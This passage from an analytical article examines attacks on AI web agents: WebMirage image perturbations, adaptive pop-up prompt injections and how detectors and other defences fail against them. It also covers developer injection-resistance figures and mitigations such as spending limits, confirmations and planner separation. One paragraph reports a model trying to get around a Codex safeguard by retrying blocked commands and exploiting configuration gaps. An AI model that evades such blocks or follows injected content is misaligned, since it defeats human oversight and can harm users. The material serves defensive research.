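The other three countermeasures check for signs that a WebMirage attack doesn't have to produce. WebSentinel searches a page's text for injected instructions, but WebMirage alters a photograph and adds no text. The caption check compares a separate description of each picture with the agent's reading of it, to catch attacks on captioning software. WebMirage can change which item the agent selects without changing how a captioner would describe the picture. WebGuard, the risk check, judges whether an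 action looks dangerous. Clicking on a backpack doesn't look dangerous when the user has asked for one, and WebGuard stopped none of the attacks.

Rewording the user's requests gave little protection either. When a language model rewrote each request in 30 ways, the average attack success rate fell only from 94.1% to 89.8%.

Han and colleagues also designed a defence specifically against WebMirage. The attack makes the model output the label of the attacker's item, so they replaced short labels such as "A" with new random six-character labels at every step. There are about 16.8 million such labels, far too many to search. On shopping tasks, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 15.9%.

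The agents had largely lost the ability to choose anything. One model completed 5.3% of ordinary tasks and followed the attack in 5.5% of cases, so its low attack rate is little evidence that it was secure. These were small, fairly old models, and newer ones may handle long labels without difficulty. Han and colleagues leave open whether the protection would last if developers trained a model to use random labels. Random labels would not help against a misperception attack, because a model that misidentifies a bag as leather will look up the bag's label itself.

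### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers. As with defences against image perturbations, some had looked robust only because earlier tests used fixed attacks.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to agents that read screens. The researchers put pop-ups on copies of pages from ten websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and the BBC. The pop-ups looked like ordinary messages, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. Each had one button, which led to a fake sign-in form, a request for permissions or a harmful download. The button's destination appeared only in the page's code, so a defence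 that used only the screenshot could not check the address.

The attacker knew how each defence worked but did not have its weights. A language model rewrote the pop-up and changed the look of the page for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the file, typed anything into the sign-in form or granted the permission before the defence raised an alarm.

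| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed pop-up | Browser-use agent, adapted pop-up | Computer-use agent, fixed pop-up | Computer-use agent, adapted pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which analyses the screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
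| A warning in the agent's instructions | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Examples of careful behaviour | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Across all the defences tested, the adapted attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on both types of agent. The fixed pop-ups already averaged about 81% and 78%, so adaptation added only about 11 and 14 percentage points. Most of the defences failed when the attacker's request sounded normal, although several of the defences tested cut success to nearly zero on older test pages, where the pop-up openly stated the malicious task.

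SnapGuard is the exception, and its results resemble those of the old image defences. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check on how complex the screenshot looked. The browser-use agent's screenshots happened to have plain borders, which pushed most of the attack pages below the check's threshold. Once the attacker could change the background, most of the protection disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The fixed pop-ups then never succeeded, but the detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, up from 1.1% for both. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Even without retraining, DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent.

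The main tests used a single open model with eight billion parameters, which is much weaker than the models in commercial agents. They also counted anything typed into a sign-in form as a successful attack, which is rather strict on the agent, since it might have typed nonsense. But the successful pages transferred to two other open models without further changes, at average rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. Perturbations rarely transfer so well when the attacker wants a specific action, though Zhang and colleagues did not test any.

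### What developers measure

The large AI companies test their own models against prompt injection, and their results are much better than the open model's. They also apply the principle of adversarial training, using written attacks instead of perturbed pixels. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for exploits in OpenAI's browser agent so that staff can fix them. OpenAI later used an attacking model called GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6.

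OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI trained Astra with the same family of automated attackers that it used in this test, so the result may somewhat overstate how well Astra resists injections.

The security company Gray Swan ran an outside test with 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario, which better reflects the threat from a persistent attacker. The Decoder reported Anthropic models' results on a Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

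| Model | Test | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
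| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The two companies may not have used the same set of attacks, so comparisons between models from the same company are safer than comparisons between Claude and GPT. Both companies have released newer models since.

Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, it resisted all 200 attempts. On the graphical interface, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the actual success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others.

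Claude Opus 5 did better still in Anthropic's browser tests, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That is strong evidence of progress against written instructions, but the best transfer attacks still made both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra misdescribe more than half of the pictures tested.

These results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. A model can learn to ignore instructions that come from a web page, but a photograph that makes nylon look like leather contains no instruction to ignore. OpenAI describes its tests as using malicious instructions in third-party content and doesn't mention optimised images. The Decoder likewise gives hidden text on a web page as its example of what Anthropic tested. A low success rate for prompt injection is therefore poor evidence that an agent resists misperception attacks.

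### Limits that hold whatever the model sees

Developers can also limit what a fooled agent is able to do. Suppose a shopping agent can spend at most $60 per order, is signed in to only one shop and has no access to a terminal. However well a perturbation works, the seller can't get more than $60 from an order or steal a private key. In general, the expected loss per order is at most

q × B,

where q is the attack's success rate and B is the most that the agent can lose. A defence that halves q may stop working when the attacker adapts, but a limit on B still holds as long as separate software enforces it.

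These limits also reduce what the agent can do. It can't buy a $75 backpack without help, or install a program the user needs. Users who often run into the limits may remove them, especially if a product offers one setting that allows everything.

Limits also have to be set up correctly. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a protected area and blocks those it considers unsafe. When OpenAI tested how its models reacted to being blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the system. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the block. These tests involved no attacker, but someone who controls an agent's output could exploit the same gaps.

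Asking the user before consequential actions restores the human check that the bank teller provided. OpenAI tested a version of this on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. The agent had a written policy on when to stop and ask, for instance before a purchase.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
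|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a lot and the newer one only a little. But the errors were accidents rather than attacks, and the policy was an instruction that the model had to follow. An agent that doesn't recognise an action as consequential won't ask about it, and an image that controls the agent's output could make it act without asking. A payment system that requires a fingerprint doesn't have this weakness.

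Confirming actions takes the user's time, and each extra question makes people less likely to read the next one carefully. If an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in a thousand is malicious, the user will approve about 25 days' worth of harmless requests, roughly 1,000, for each harmful one. Asking only about payments, deletions and messages makes more sense than asking about every click.

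### Keeping untrusted content away from decisions

A more ambitious design separates the agent's decision-making from its reading of web pages. A planner receives only the user's request and writes out the steps in advance: search this shop for leather backpacks, find the cheapest one, ask for approval, buy it. A second model reads the pages but has no tools. It can only fill in blanks in the plan, such as an item's number or price, and ordinary software rejects any other kind of answer.

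If a perturbed picture takes over the second model, that model can return the wrong item number, but it can't add a step that emails a private key. The design reduces a command attack to something like a misperception attack, even if the perturbation goes undetected and the model can't resist it.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions two related methods that Microsoft has worked on, spotlighting and FIDES. Spotlighting marks untrusted input so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. FIDES tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to stop untrusted information from influencing sensitive actions. The difference matters under attack because spotlighting still depends on the model treating marked text as untrusted, while FIDES enforces its rules in software.

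Both are harder to apply to screenshots than to text. An email arrives separately from the user's request, so software can label it as untrusted. A screenshot of a shopping site may combine the site's menu, a seller's photograph and an advertisement in a single image, and the software would have to identify who supplied each region. A browser can often do this from the page's code, but a program that receives only the screenshot can't.

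The separation also makes an agent less flexible. Many agents choose each click after looking at the latest screenshot, because they can't know in advance what a page will contain. A planner that never sees the page can't react to a sold-out product or a new step at the checkout unless the plan already allows for it. Some requests also require the agent to follow instructions it reads, such as "do what my manager's email says". An agent with strict separation can't carry out that request safely without further rules about which senders and actions to trust.

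### When the wrong choice looks like the task

These limits do little to stop a seller whose nylon backpack looks like leather to the agent. The purchase is within the spending limit, the user chose the shop, and picking an item is the second model's task under the plan. The agent may then ask, "Shall I buy this leather backpack for $55?" The question contains the agent's mistake, so even an attentive user who relies on it would say yes.

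WebMirage shows that an agent rarely corrects such a choice later. When Han and colleagues let one of their agents continue to the end of the task, it selected the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases and completed the resulting purchase or booking in 86.9%. Of the attacks that failed after the selection, 90.6% failed because of page errors, pop-ups or sign-in requirements, and 9.4% because the agent drifted away from the attacker's item.

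A developer could have a second model check the picture, but this may help less than it seems to, because perturbations that transfer well tend to fool several models at once. If two models each misread a picture 60% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong 36% of the time. If their errors overlap, that figure could be as high as 60%. Running the check on a compressed or slightly blurred copy might catch some weaker attacks, but an attacker can prepare for that.

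Using evidence that the attacker can't change by altering pixels should help more. The agent could compare the photograph with the listed material, customer reviews or the manufacturer's own page, and ask the user if the photograph doesn't match them. A seller could also lie in the description, but that would leave written proof, which the perturbation was meant to avoid. These checks would slow each purchase and lead to more questions about honest listings, since sellers often leave out details or get them wrong.

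The confirmation request could also show the original photograph and the seller's description next to the agent's summary. A buyer who looks at the photograph sees nylon, because the perturbation was designed to fool only the model. For small purchases that nobody wants to check, a right to return the item may protect the user better than any of the detectors tested on WebMirage.
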